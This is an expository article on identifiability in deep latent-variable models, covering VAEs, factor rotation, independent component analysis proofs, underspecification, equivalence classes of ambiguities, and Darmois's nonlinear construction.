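# Identifiability in deep latent-variable models: what it means, why it matters, and where it fails

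## What it means for a model to be identifiable

In statistics, a model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters, the adjustable numbers or functions that distinguish one version of the model from another. It is non-identifiable if two different parameter settings predict the same data, because no amount of data could then favour one over the other. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to work out how demand for a good responds to its price, because they had only the prices and quantities of actual trades, which also depend on supply. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identifiability in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) credits Philip Wright with pointing out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve.

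The problem came back with deep learning. Many neural networks that generate images or summarise scientific measurements are deep latent-variable models, which explain data using hidden quantities. Researchers want to interpret these quantities as facts about the world, but for most commonly used models, nobody has proved that the data determine them uniquely.

### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

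A latent variable is a quantity that a model assumes lies behind the data but that nobody observes. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of 2,000 genes in each of 50,000 cells. The measurements, x, are on file. The type of each cell is not, and a latent-variable model treats it as a hidden variable z. The model needs two ingredients. The prior, p(z), is the probability of each value of z before anyone looks at the measurements: how common each cell type is. The decoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns z into data: the typical gene activity of a cell of that type, with random noise on top. Together the decoder and the noise give the likelihood p_θ(x | z), the probability of the measurements given the latent variable, where θ stands for all the model's parameters. Averaging over the values that z might have taken gives the distribution of the data alone:

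p_θ(x) = ∫ p_θ(x | z) p_θ(z) dz

We write P_θ for this distribution, which no longer includes the latent variable. The data carry information about θ only through P_θ, and this causes most identifiability problems.

The best-known deep model of this kind is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced as a way to fit such models when the integral is too hard to compute. In their standard example z is a list of continuous numbers, and the prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. One coordinate might then track cell type and another the cell's stage of division, though nothing in the set-up says that they must. Kingma and Welling add a second network, the encoder q_φ(z | x), which takes a data point and returns a guess at the latent values behind it. Training adjusts both networks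 to raise a lower bound on log p_θ(x):

E_q[log p_θ(x | z)] − KL(q_φ(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards latent codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the data. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. This term penalises codes that deviate from the prior. The bound is lower than log p_θ(x) by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true posterior p_θ(z | x), the distribution of the latent values given the data point.

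After training, the biologist can feed each cell through the encoder, plot the codes and look for groups. There is less reason to interpret those groups biologically if another model with quite different codes would have fitted the measurements just as well.

### The formal definition, and a coin

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each θ in some set Θ. It is identifiable if the map from θ to P_θ is injective, that is, one-to-one:

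if P_θ1 = P_θ2, then θ1 = θ2.

The ordinary (Bernoulli) model of a coin is identifiable. It has one parameter, the probability θ of heads, and different values of θ give different frequencies of heads, so we can learn θ from the observed frequency after enough flips.

The other model has a latent variable. A computer draws a number z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then shows heads if z is zero or more and tails otherwise. The probability of heads is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so it depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. For example, it is Φ(1), or about 0.841, when (μ, σ) is (1, 1), (2, 2), or any other pair with μ = σ. Even with unlimited data, an observer can learn only the ratio. All the pairs with the same ratio form an equivalence class, the set of parameters that give the same distribution of the observed data.

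Fixing σ = 1 makes μ identifiable, and the model can still produce every probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. Probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same convention. Lewbel calls such a restriction a free normalisation when it leaves every quantity of interest unchanged, but he warns that it is not always free. If z were the number of dollars by which a customer's valuation exceeded a price, its scale would be meaningful, and setting σ = 1 would be a claim about how much customers' valuations vary.

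The cell model has the same defect, and more gene sequencing would not fix it. If we swap the labels of cell types 1 and 2 in both the prior and the decoder, the predicted measurements do not change. Few biologists would mind this ambiguity. Statisticians call such a model identifiable "up to" relabelling, meaning that the data determine everything except which label each type gets. Other ambiguities are more harmful, such as rotations of the latent axes, which can mix cell type with stage of division.

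### A property of the model, under unlimited data

Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model, not of the method used to estimate it, so a better optimiser will not distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 2). A program may return (1, 1) every time, perhaps because it always starts its search nearby, but that consistency comes from the program and is not evidence about the coin.

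In a VAE, two parameter settings with the same P_θ have the same p_θ(x) for every data point, but they can differ in the lower bound that training maximises, because the encoder may approximate one posterior better than the other. The choice of encoder can therefore lead training to one member of an equivalence class rather than another, and we cannot tell from the fit to the data whether that member is closer to the true parameters.

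The opposite mistake is to blame the model for a fault in the estimation method. Lewbel gives an example in which someone estimates the mean of a variable W by choosing ζ to minimise the average of (W − |ζ|)². If the true mean is 3, then 3 and −3 do equally well, because the objective depends only on the absolute value of ζ. The mean is still identifiable from the distribution of W.

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true parameter as the sample grows. No consistent estimator can exist for a non-identifiable parameter, because the flips have the same distribution whether the truth is (1, 1) or (2, 2), and a procedure that converged to one would be wrong whenever the truth was the other. Identifiability is therefore necessary for consistent estimation, but it is not sufficient. Training can stall at a poor solution even when the best one is unique. The available estimators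 of an identifiable parameter may also behave badly. Lewbel gives the example of the mean of a variable with very thick tails. The distribution determines this mean, but there may be no estimator of it whose average squared error shrinks to zero.

### One answer, or the right one

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that much of the machine-learning literature conflates. Statistical identifiability means that every optimal solution gives the same representation (the codes a network assigns to its inputs), up to some simple change such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches a real component of the process that generated the data. A representation may therefore be unique in the first sense and still be wrong. The paper traces the first notion to textbook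 mathematical statistics and the second to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution.

A model can be identifiable and still be wrong. Suppose analysts fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Under the usual conditions there is exactly one best line, so every analyst with enough data reports the same slope, even though the true relationship is not a line. Similarly, a thousand retrained networks could agree on a latent code for each cell that corresponds to nothing in biology.

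Nelson and colleagues also relax both definitions so that representations need only agree to within a small tolerance ε. Exact agreement is hard to achieve with networks trained on finite data and stopped early.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, are warier of the structural goal. They note that talk of recovering the true latent factors assumes that those factors objectively exist and that the model contains the true distribution. These assumptions are fairly easy to accept for cell types but much harder for a single latent coordinate of a VAE trained on photographs.

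### Weights, decoder, latent variables and predictions

In a deep model, the "parameters" in the definition can refer to several things, and the data may determine some of them but not others.

Network weights are almost never identifiable. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A single layer of 100 units can be ordered in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits. This doesn't affect prediction, but Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a paper on language models, that weight settings which compute the same function can respond differently to further training. For example, if a unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function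 unchanged, but the next step of gradient descent will produce a different function than it would have without the rescaling.

Even if we treat all weight settings that compute the same function as one, the decoder function may still be ambiguous. If a transformation A moves every latent value z to A(z), and a new decoder undoes A before applying the old decoder, then each A(z) produces the same data that z did. If the model also allows the distribution of the transformed values as a prior, the two versions have the same P_θ, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy call A an indeterminacy transformation. Doubling every latent value is an example if the prior's scale is free, but the VAE's fixed Gaussian prior rules it out.

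Whether the latent variables behind particular data points are identifiable usually depends on whether the decoder is, but noise complicates this. If there is no noise and the decoder never maps two latent values to the same data point, knowing the decoder is enough to recover z from x. With noise, even a fully known model yields only a posterior distribution over z. In the coin model with μ = 1 and σ = 1 known, a head shows only that z was at least zero, so it could have been 0.2 or 1.7. Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that calling latent variables identifiable is a slight abuse of terminology, and they limit their formal definition to parameters.

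Non-identifiability is much less of a problem for predictions, because anything computed from P_θ alone, such as the probability that gene A is active given that gene B is, has the same value for every member of an equivalence class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy extend the idea to any downstream task. A task is identifiable if its output is the same for all parameters with the same data distribution. For example, swapping the labels of cell types doesn't change whether two cells are of the same type, but it can change whether a particular cell is of type 1.

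The data distribution determines even a model's predictions only on inputs that can occur. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small language model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" has probability zero under that source, so the training distribution does not constrain how a model continues it. They checked whether continuations of such prompts at least balanced the a's and b's. The ordinary model's continuations did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds. They also trained two versions with an extra training term that pushed one towards the rule and the other away from it. These reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates. This is more serious than a reordering of hidden units because the models differ in their visible behaviour.

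### Local, generic and set identifiability

When full identifiability fails or is too hard to prove, statisticians fall back on weaker forms, which Lewbel sets out.

- A parameter is locally identifiable if no other value sufficiently close to it gives the same distribution of the data.
- A model is generically identifiable if the parameter values that share their data distribution with some other value make up a negligible part of the parameter space, one that a random draw would hit with probability zero.
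- A parameter is set identifiable if the data rule out some values without narrowing the rest to one.

The latent coin is set identifiable because the flips narrow (μ, σ) to a single ray. It is not locally identifiable, because (1.001, 1.001) gives the same distribution of flips as (1, 1). A model with two distinct cell types can be locally identifiable even though swapping the labels gives an equivalent setting, because the swapped setting is not close to the original. If the two types had identical gene activity, we could not determine their proportions from the data. Generic identifiability allows such exceptional cases.

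A model can fail to be identifiable even when we compare only nearby parameter values. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that when a model leaves the distribution of its latent variables flexible, a matching change in that distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the other parameters.

### Underspecified pipelines

The definitions so far concern models. A neighbouring idea, underspecification, concerns training procedures, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave it its usual definition. A pipeline takes training data from a distribution P and returns a predictor f, a function from inputs to labels, out of some class F. Its risk is its expected error on fresh data from the same source, R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ scores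 a single prediction. In practice engineers estimate the risk on held-out data, examples from P that they kept out of training. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, near-optimal risk. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of these predictors F*. With an explicit tolerance ε,

F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ the lowest achievable risk + ε}.

Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every pipeline underspecified, since changing one weight by a billionth gives another predictor with almost the same risk. The definition matters when predictors in F* behave differently on data from a distribution other than P. The pipeline might then return a predictor that works on the new data or one that fails, and the held-out score does not show which. D'Amour and colleagues then looked for such differences in working systems, from image classifiers to models trained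 on medical records.

A model is non-identifiable when different parameter values give exactly the same data distribution, so they cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data. Underspecification means that different trained models get nearly equal scores, which in practice are computed from finite data. Either problem can occur without the other.

The latent coin is non-identifiable, but a pipeline that forecasts its flips need not be meaningfully underspecified. After a million flips, any sensible procedure will estimate the probability of heads to within about a thousandth of 0.841. Different runs may store different values of μ and σ but will make nearly the same forecasts.

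For the reverse case, suppose that a disease score equals the activity of gene A plus noise of variance one, and that gene B has a correlation of 0.999 with gene A (both with variance one). A linear regression on the two genes is identifiable because, as long as the correlation is not perfect, it would put all the weight on gene A given unlimited data. A predictor that uses gene A alone has a mean squared error of 1.000, and one that uses gene B alone has 1.002. On 1,000 held-out patients, that difference is smaller than its sampling error of about 0.003. In a population where the genes vary independently, the errors of the same two predictors become 1 and 3. Polygenic risk scores, which predict traits from many genetic variants, have the same problem because many of the variants are nearly collinear.

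An epidemic model shows how one problem can gradually become the other. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an outbreak with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of infectiousness. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine little beyond that difference. With time in days, β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Yet the standard equations predict a peak with about 23% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 40% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found fitted pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the pair returned by the fitting procedure depended on its starting value for D. Counts from the whole epidemic would determine both parameters, even though the equations are the same.

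Reizinger and colleagues combine the two ideas. They call a property of a distribution ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution within a KL divergence of ε lacks it. They prove that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can be ε-non-identifiable. In a simplified setting, for any ε > 0 and long enough prompts, a model with this ability has a neighbour within ε that lacks it, and the two would have almost the same test loss.

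Authors often use these terms loosely. D'Amour and colleagues define F* as a set of predictors, but their introduction gives "different weight configurations" as an example of underspecification, which would include swapping two hidden units even though that leaves the predictor unchanged. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) uses "identifiability" as shorthand for generic identifiability up to label swapping. "Weak" is the least consistently used term. For Xi and Bloem-Reddy, a weakly identifiable model has an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove, while a strongly identifiable model has none. For an econometrician, a weakly identified parameter is unique, but the usual standard errors are unreliable until the sample is large enough.

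## How much uniqueness is lost: permutation, scaling, rotation and wider classes

Calling a model weakly identifiable is not very informative unless we also state which ambiguity remains. One of the more harmful ambiguities is rotation of the latent axes, which psychologists encountered in factor analysis long before deep learning. The decoder in factor analysis is only a matrix, so we can work out the whole ambiguity by hand.

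### Factor analysis and the rotation of factors

Factor analysis explains a set of measurements by latent variables called factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues write the model as

x = As + n

where x lists the measurements, s lists the factors and n is noise. The matrix A is the decoder. Its entries, the loadings, give the change in each measurement when one factor rises by one unit. In the classical model the factors are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one.

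Now take any orthogonal matrix U, which is a rotation or a reflection and satisfies UUᵀ = I, the identity matrix. Inserting UUᵀ between A and s changes nothing:

As = A(UUᵀ)s = (AU)(Uᵀs)

If U is an orthogonal matrix, the loadings AU with the factors Uᵀs give the same measurements as A with s. The new factors also have the same prior as s, because a linear transformation of Gaussian variables is Gaussian and the covariance of Uᵀs is UᵀU = I. Both versions therefore belong to the model, and no data can distinguish them.

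Suppose x holds students' scores on a verbal test and an arithmetic test, measured from the average, and ignore the noise. Let A be diag(2, 1). One unit of verbal ability then adds two points to the verbal score, one unit of arithmetic ability adds one point to the arithmetic score, and neither ability affects the other test. Rotating by 45 degrees gives these loadings:

| | Original factor 1 | Original factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
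|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal score | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Arithmetic score | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first rotated factor raises both scores, so a psychologist would probably call it general ability. The second lowers the verbal score and raises the arithmetic one, which looks like a leaning towards numbers. The verbal variance is still 1.41² + 1.41² = 4, and the arithmetic variance is still 0.71² + 0.71² = 1. General ability contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 to the covariance between the scores and the leaning contributes −1, so the covariance is still zero. The rotated model therefore predicts the same distribution of scores, because the covariance matrix is still diag(4, 1) and a Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no other parameters. We cannot tell from the scores whether there are two separate abilities or a general ability and a leaning, however many students sit the tests.

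Counting parameters gives the same answer. With ten factors and ten measurements, A has 100 entries, but the covariance matrix has only 55 distinct ones. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2025) distinguish rotation from a problem caused by noise. The data determine only the total covariance AAᵀ + Σ, where Σ is the noise covariance. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have variances 5 and 2, the factors might contribute 4 and 1, with noise adding 1 to each, or the scores might be pure noise. Separating the factors' contribution from the noise requires further restrictions on A.

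*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces factor rotation in psychology to Louis Thurstone, who in the 1930s wanted each factor to be a scientifically meaningful category. In 1958 Henry Kaiser introduced Varimax, which picks the rotation that makes the squared entries in each column vary as much as possible, so that a few are large and the rest are close to zero. Charles Spearman was among those who objected to rotation, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin made the objection precise by showing that all rotations fit equally well under the Gaussian model. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi's version: if we can rotate the factors freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Textbooks repeat the objection but also report that rotation often makes factors easier to interpret.

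Restricting the loadings can remove the rotation ambiguity. Anderson and Rubin required A to be lower triangular with a positive diagonal, so that the first measurement depends only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. No rotation except the identity preserves this pattern. But as Moran and Aragam point out, it ties the factors to whichever measurements are listed first. They also describe a restriction that requires every factor to have at least two "anchor" features, which are measurements that depend on that factor alone. Analysts need not know the anchors in advance, since under some further conditions they can find them from the covariances. Both restrictions rule out the general-ability reading of the test scores by assumption.

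### Independent component analysis

The other solution is to change the prior. Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear decoder and the independent latent variables, called components, but assumes they are not Gaussian.

Non-Gaussian components help because rotating them can make them dependent. If two independent components are uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Two independent standard Gaussians form a round cloud, which rotation leaves unchanged. Rohe and Zeng cite James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this symmetry.

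The basic model is x = As, with as many components as measurements, an invertible A and no noise. If the components are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine them up to order and scale (including sign). Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and it has been well known since Comon's 1994 work.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for components whose log densities have continuous second derivatives. Suppose two analysts explain the same data x, one with independent components s and the other with independent components y, each scaled to variance one. Each set is an invertible linear function of x, so y = Qs for some matrix Q. Both sets have identity covariance, so QQᵀ = I and Q is orthogonal. We need to show that Q only reorders components and flips signs.

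Write gᵢ for the log density of sᵢ and hₖ for that of yₖ. Orthogonal matrices do not stretch volume, and the log density of independent variables is a sum, so

Σₖ hₖ(yₖ) = Σᵢ gᵢ(sᵢ), where s = Qᵀy.

Differentiate both sides with respect to yₖ and then yₗ, for two different coordinates k and l. The left side becomes zero because none of its terms contains both coordinates. This leaves

Σᵢ qₖᵢ qₗᵢ gᵢ″(sᵢ) = 0.

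Together with the case k = l, these equations give the matrix equation QDQᵀ = C, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries gᵢ″(sᵢ) and C is another diagonal matrix. The columns of Q are therefore eigenvectors of C, and the entries of D are the eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are all different, its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes. So if the entries of D all differ at even one point s, every column of Q has a single non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1.

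Non-Gaussianity guarantees that such a point exists. Only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative. For any other component, gᵢ″ varies, and by continuity it takes every value in some interval, so we can choose the sᵢ to make the entries of D distinct.

With only two components, Q can be a rotation by an angle θ, and the whole condition reduces to one equation:

cos θ sin θ [g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

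For standard Gaussians, both second derivatives are −1 everywhere, so the bracket is always zero. Every angle is therefore allowed, and the rotation problem remains. For a logistic density with variance one, the second derivative is about −1.64 at the centre and close to zero in the tails. Setting s₁ = 0 and making s₂ large gives a non-zero bracket, which leaves only multiples of 90 degrees. These rotations only swap the components or change their signs.

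The bracket is zero everywhere only if both second derivatives are constant, so one Gaussian component doesn't break identifiability. Moran and Aragam note that two do. In the proof, two Gaussian components give D a repeated eigenvalue, so the corresponding eigenvectors can rotate into each other, but the remaining components are still determined.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and real components may be only slightly non-Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng show that principal component analysis followed by Varimax recovers independent factors if they are leptokurtic, meaning that their kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time is leptokurtic. So when Thurstone looked for sparse factors, he was unknowingly checking the condition that makes the rotation identifiable.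 When Rohe and Zeng applied the method to the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the principal components showed radial streaks, and Varimax lined them up with the axes.

This defence of rotation does not help when the factors are nearly Gaussian. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derives a sample size sufficient for Varimax to recover the rotation. This sample size grows like 1/(κ − 3)² as the kurtosis κ approaches 3, the Gaussian value, so halving κ − 3 roughly quadruples it. It is not known whether that many observations are necessary.

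### Ambiguities that both the decoder and the prior allow

Triangular loadings restrict the decoder, and non-Gaussian components restrict the prior. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that, under fairly general conditions, every identifiability result works through one of these restrictions or both. Let F be the set of decoders that a model allows and P_z the set of priors. Their theorem is

A(M) = A(F) ∩ A(P_z)

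where each A(·) is a set of invertible transformations of the latent space, unrelated to the loadings matrix A.

- A(F) contains every transformation that we can build from two allowed decoders by decoding with one and inverting the other: T = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a.
- A(P_z) contains every transformation that turns one allowed prior into another, or into itself.
- A(M) contains the indeterminacy transformations of the model, the changes of latent variables that the data cannot detect.

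If two models have the same data distribution, then f_a(Z_a) and f_b(Z_b) are equal in distribution. Applying f_b⁻¹ to both shows that T = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a maps Z_a to a variable with the distribution of Z_b. T therefore transforms one allowed prior into another, and it also relates two allowed decoders through f_a = f_b ∘ T. Conversely, any T with both properties gives a pair of models that cannot be distinguished using any amount of data.

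The theorem explains why scaling is an ambiguity in ICA but not in factor analysis, although both models have the form x = As. With square, invertible loadings, A(F) is the set of all invertible matrices in both models, so the difference comes from the priors. Factor analysis allows only the standard Gaussian. Rotations leave that distribution unchanged, so they remain an ambiguity, but doubling a factor is ruled out because it would raise the variance from one to four. ICA allows any independent non-Gaussian components. A doubled component is still independent and non-Gaussian, and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged. A rotation that mixes the components would make them dependent, so it is ruled out.

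Learning the prior from data leaves ambiguities that a fixed prior would exclude. Setting every ICA component's variance to one, as most users do, removes the scaling ambiguity but leaves the components' order and sign undetermined. If a two-component model also specified a different asymmetric distribution for each component, order and sign would be determined too, and the model would be strongly identifiable. The analyst would need some reason to believe in those particular distributions.

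Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe their theorem as descriptive rather than constructive, because the two sets must still be worked out for each model. For a flexible neural decoder, A(F) can be very large, so most of the constraints needed for identifiability must come from the prior.

The theorem also requires every decoder to be injective, meaning that it never sends two latent values to the same output, and all decoders to have the same image, the set of outputs they can reach. Otherwise f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a may not exist. For example, f(z) = |z| is not injective because it sends 2 and −2 to the same output. Square invertible matrices meet both conditions, but the decoder of a VAE need not be injective. The noise model must also be fixed and must keep different noiseless distributions different after noise is applied. Adding Gaussian noise of known variance meets this condition, but a single yes-or-no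 measurement with probability f(z) of "yes" does not, because the data then determine only the average of f(z).

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that when the noise is free to vary, two models can predict the same data without being relabellings of each other. In their example, a test has two results, u and v. In one model, three-quarters of people have trait a and the rest have trait b. The test returns u for two-thirds of those with a, and v for everyone else. In the other model, traits c and d are equally common, and the test returns u for c and v for d without error. Both models predict each result half the time. But a person who gets v has an even chance of having a under the first model and certainly has d under the second, so no relabelling reconciles them. As with the noise in factor analysis, variation that is measurement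 error in one model is a real difference between people in the other. Squires and Ravikumar extend the intersection theorem to random decoders, provided that each decoder is an injective function followed by the same noise process.

Injectivity is not always necessary either. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) drops it when the decoder is affine on each of finitely many regions and the prior is a mixture of Gaussians. Under further conditions, the data still determine the prior and the decoder up to a single affine map.

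### A ladder of equivalence classes

The ambiguities that recur in this literature can be roughly ordered by how much uniqueness is lost. In the table, z is the code that one fitted model assigns to a data point, and ẑ is the code that an equivalent model assigns to the same point. The last four columns show whether a conclusion drawn from one set of codes must also hold for the other.

| What remains open | Relation between the codes | Straight-line distances | Naming single factors | Independence tests on single factors | Linear classification |
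|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (strongly identifiable) | ẑ = z | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permutation and scaling | ẑⱼ = aⱼ z_π(j) | No | Yes, after matching | Yes, after matching | Yes |
| Permutation and a nonlinear map of each component | ẑⱼ = gⱼ(z_π(j)) | No | Yes, but without units | Yes, after matching | No |
| Orthogonal map | ẑ = Uz | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Affine map | ẑ = Lz + c | No | No | No | Yes |
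| Any smooth invertible map | ẑ = T(z) | No | No | No | No |

Here π is a reordering of the components, each aⱼ is a non-zero number, each gⱼ is an invertible function of one variable, and L is an invertible matrix. "After matching" means after working out which component of one model corresponds to which component of the other.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a paper on evaluating identifiability, gives small examples of such relations. The codes ẑ₁ = 2z₃, ẑ₂ = −z₁ and ẑ₃ = 0.5z₂ differ from z only by permutation and scaling, while ẑⱼ = z³_π(j) transforms each component nonlinearly. The paper calls identifiability up to permutation and scaling the strongest form, though Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider it a weak one.

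A model that is identifiable up to rotation preserves distances but loses the individual factors, while one that is identifiable up to permutation and scaling keeps the factors but loses distances, so the two cannot be strictly ranked. For example, if three cells lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), the second is the closest to the first. An equivalent model that triples the first coordinate moves the second cell to (3, 0), and the third is now the closest. A biologist who groups cells by nearest neighbours would therefore prefer a model identifiable up to rotation, but permutation and scaling would be the better ambiguity for interpreting what each coordinate measures.

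Linear classification, which separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, is more robust. Any affine map from one set of codes to another carries a flat boundary to a flat boundary. A fitted classifier may still change if its training penalises large weights, since the penalty depends on the scale of the codes. Separate nonlinear maps of the coordinates can bend the boundary. For example, the line z₁ + z₂ = 1 becomes a curve when both coordinates are cubed. A threshold on a single factor remains a threshold, because a continuous invertible function of one variable is either always increasing or always decreasing.

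*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) shows that one kind of distance between codes can be identified even when the codes themselves are determined only up to an arbitrary smooth map. It is the length of the shortest path between the decoded points along the surface that the decoder traces out in data space, rather than the length of a straight line between the codes. Suppose a decoder maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto a half-circle of radius one at constant speed. The codes 0, 0.5 and 1 are evenly spaced. An equivalent model with ẑ = (z + z²)/2 puts the same points at 0, 0.375 and 1, so the middle code is closer to the first than to the last. Measured along the half-circle, the middle point is π/2 from each end in both models.

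Syrota and colleagues prove this for smooth, injective decoders that share a common image, have a bounded latent space, and never flatten any latent direction. They find that straight-line distances are identifiable only if the decoder is forced to have no curvature. But their solution depends on how we measure length in data space. If a biologist rescales the activity of one gene, the paths change length, and the model does not determine which scale is right.

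### Judging an ambiguity by the task

How much identifiability a model needs depends on its use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the internal activations of language models and proposes that affine identifiability is enough for classifying inputs into two classes. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, may need only blockwise identifiability, where coordinates can mix within a group of related concepts but not between groups. Editing a single piece of knowledge would require identifying the individual components. The paper lists the weakest class that is sufficient in practice as an open question.

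Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a general way to check whether a task is identifiable, meaning that every equivalent model gives the same output. They split the task into two steps. The first selects points in the latent space, such as the codes of two students, and the second computes an output from those points, the data and the model. The task is identifiable if an indeterminacy transformation moves the selected points along with everything else and leaves the result of the second step unchanged. The distance between two students' codes passes this test under rotation because both codes turn together.

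Some popular uses of generative models rely on latent coordinates, which have no meaning outside a particular model. Suppose two laboratories fit equivalent models and each decodes the latent point (1, 0). In the school-test example, one laboratory gets a student two points above average on the verbal test and average in arithmetic. The other gets a student 1.41 points above average on the verbal test and 0.71 above in arithmetic.

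Researchers often demonstrate disentanglement, the separation of features into different latent coordinates, by encoding a real image, shifting one coordinate and decoding the result. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the result is identifiable for every image, coordinate and size of shift only if the remaining ambiguity is at most a translation of the latent space. Permutation and scaling leave too much ambiguity, because a shift of one unit then has no fixed size. A series of images in which only the hair colour changes may fairly describe one trained model, but another model that fits the data equally well could produce a different series from the same image.

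Independence tests are less demanding, because they give the same answer even if the data determine each latent component only up to an invertible nonlinear map. Applying an invertible function to a single variable doesn't change whether it is independent of another. Some causal discovery methods, for example, fit an ICA model to two observed variables and then test each variable against each latent component. If X₁ causes X₂ and not the reverse, X₁ is independent of the component that represents the other influences on X₂. A rotation would invalidate the test by mixing those influences with X₁.

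Xi and Bloem-Reddy judge identifiability by tasks, which lets them justify it without appealing to true latent factors. They require only that two research groups with equivalent fits to the same data reach the same conclusion. Joshi and colleagues similarly treat identifiability as a statement about which structure we can recover from the evidence, not about which entities exist.

Recovering the original sources is still a sensible goal when ICA separates a recording of mixed signals, because the sources are real and an experimenter can compare them with the recovered ones. Agreement between groups can also be worthless. For example, Syrota and colleagues mention a "distance" that is one between any two different points and zero between a point and itself. It is the same in every equivalent model but contains almost no information about the data.

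New kinds of evidence can shrink an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Tutoring might similarly distinguish the two accounts of the test scores. If a course raised arithmetic scores by one point and left verbal scores alone, only one factor would have to change in the account with two separate abilities, while both would have to rise by 0.71 in the account with a general ability and a leaning. This favours separate abilities only if we assume that tutoring acts on one factor at a time.

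## Proofs that flexible latent-variable models are not identifiable

Linear ICA can recover its components because rotating non-Gaussian components makes them dependent. The proof only has to rule out other linear decoders. Most deep models allow the decoder to be almost any smooth function, and some nonlinear mixings keep the components independent whatever their distributions. Georges Darmois described one such mixing in 1952.

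### Darmois's construction

Suppose a school records each student's verbal score x₁ and arithmetic score x₂. Darmois's construction keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with

z = P(arithmetic score < x₂ | verbal score = x₁).

The variable z is the fraction of students with the same verbal score who did worse in arithmetic than this student, which is the conditional distribution function evaluated at the student's own scores. If the scores are continuous, z is uniform between 0 and 1 within every group of students who share a verbal score, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and z determine x₂, so some decoder turns them back into the original scores.

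For example, let both scores be Gaussian with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.6. Among students with verbal score x₁, the arithmetic scores have mean 0.6x₁ and standard deviation 0.8. One student scores 1 on the verbal test and 1.4 in arithmetic, and another scores −1 and 0.2. Both are one standard deviation above the mean for their group, so both have z = 0.84. We could instead keep the arithmetic score and compute the verbal percentile among students with the same arithmetic score. That puts the first student at 0.58 and the second at 0.08. Both models have independent components and reproduce the scores exactly, but the two students share a latent value only in the first model.

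*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, because independence alone would let us treat any observed variable as one of the hidden components. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that the construction also works if we transform the data first, so we could start from a smooth mixture of the two scores instead.

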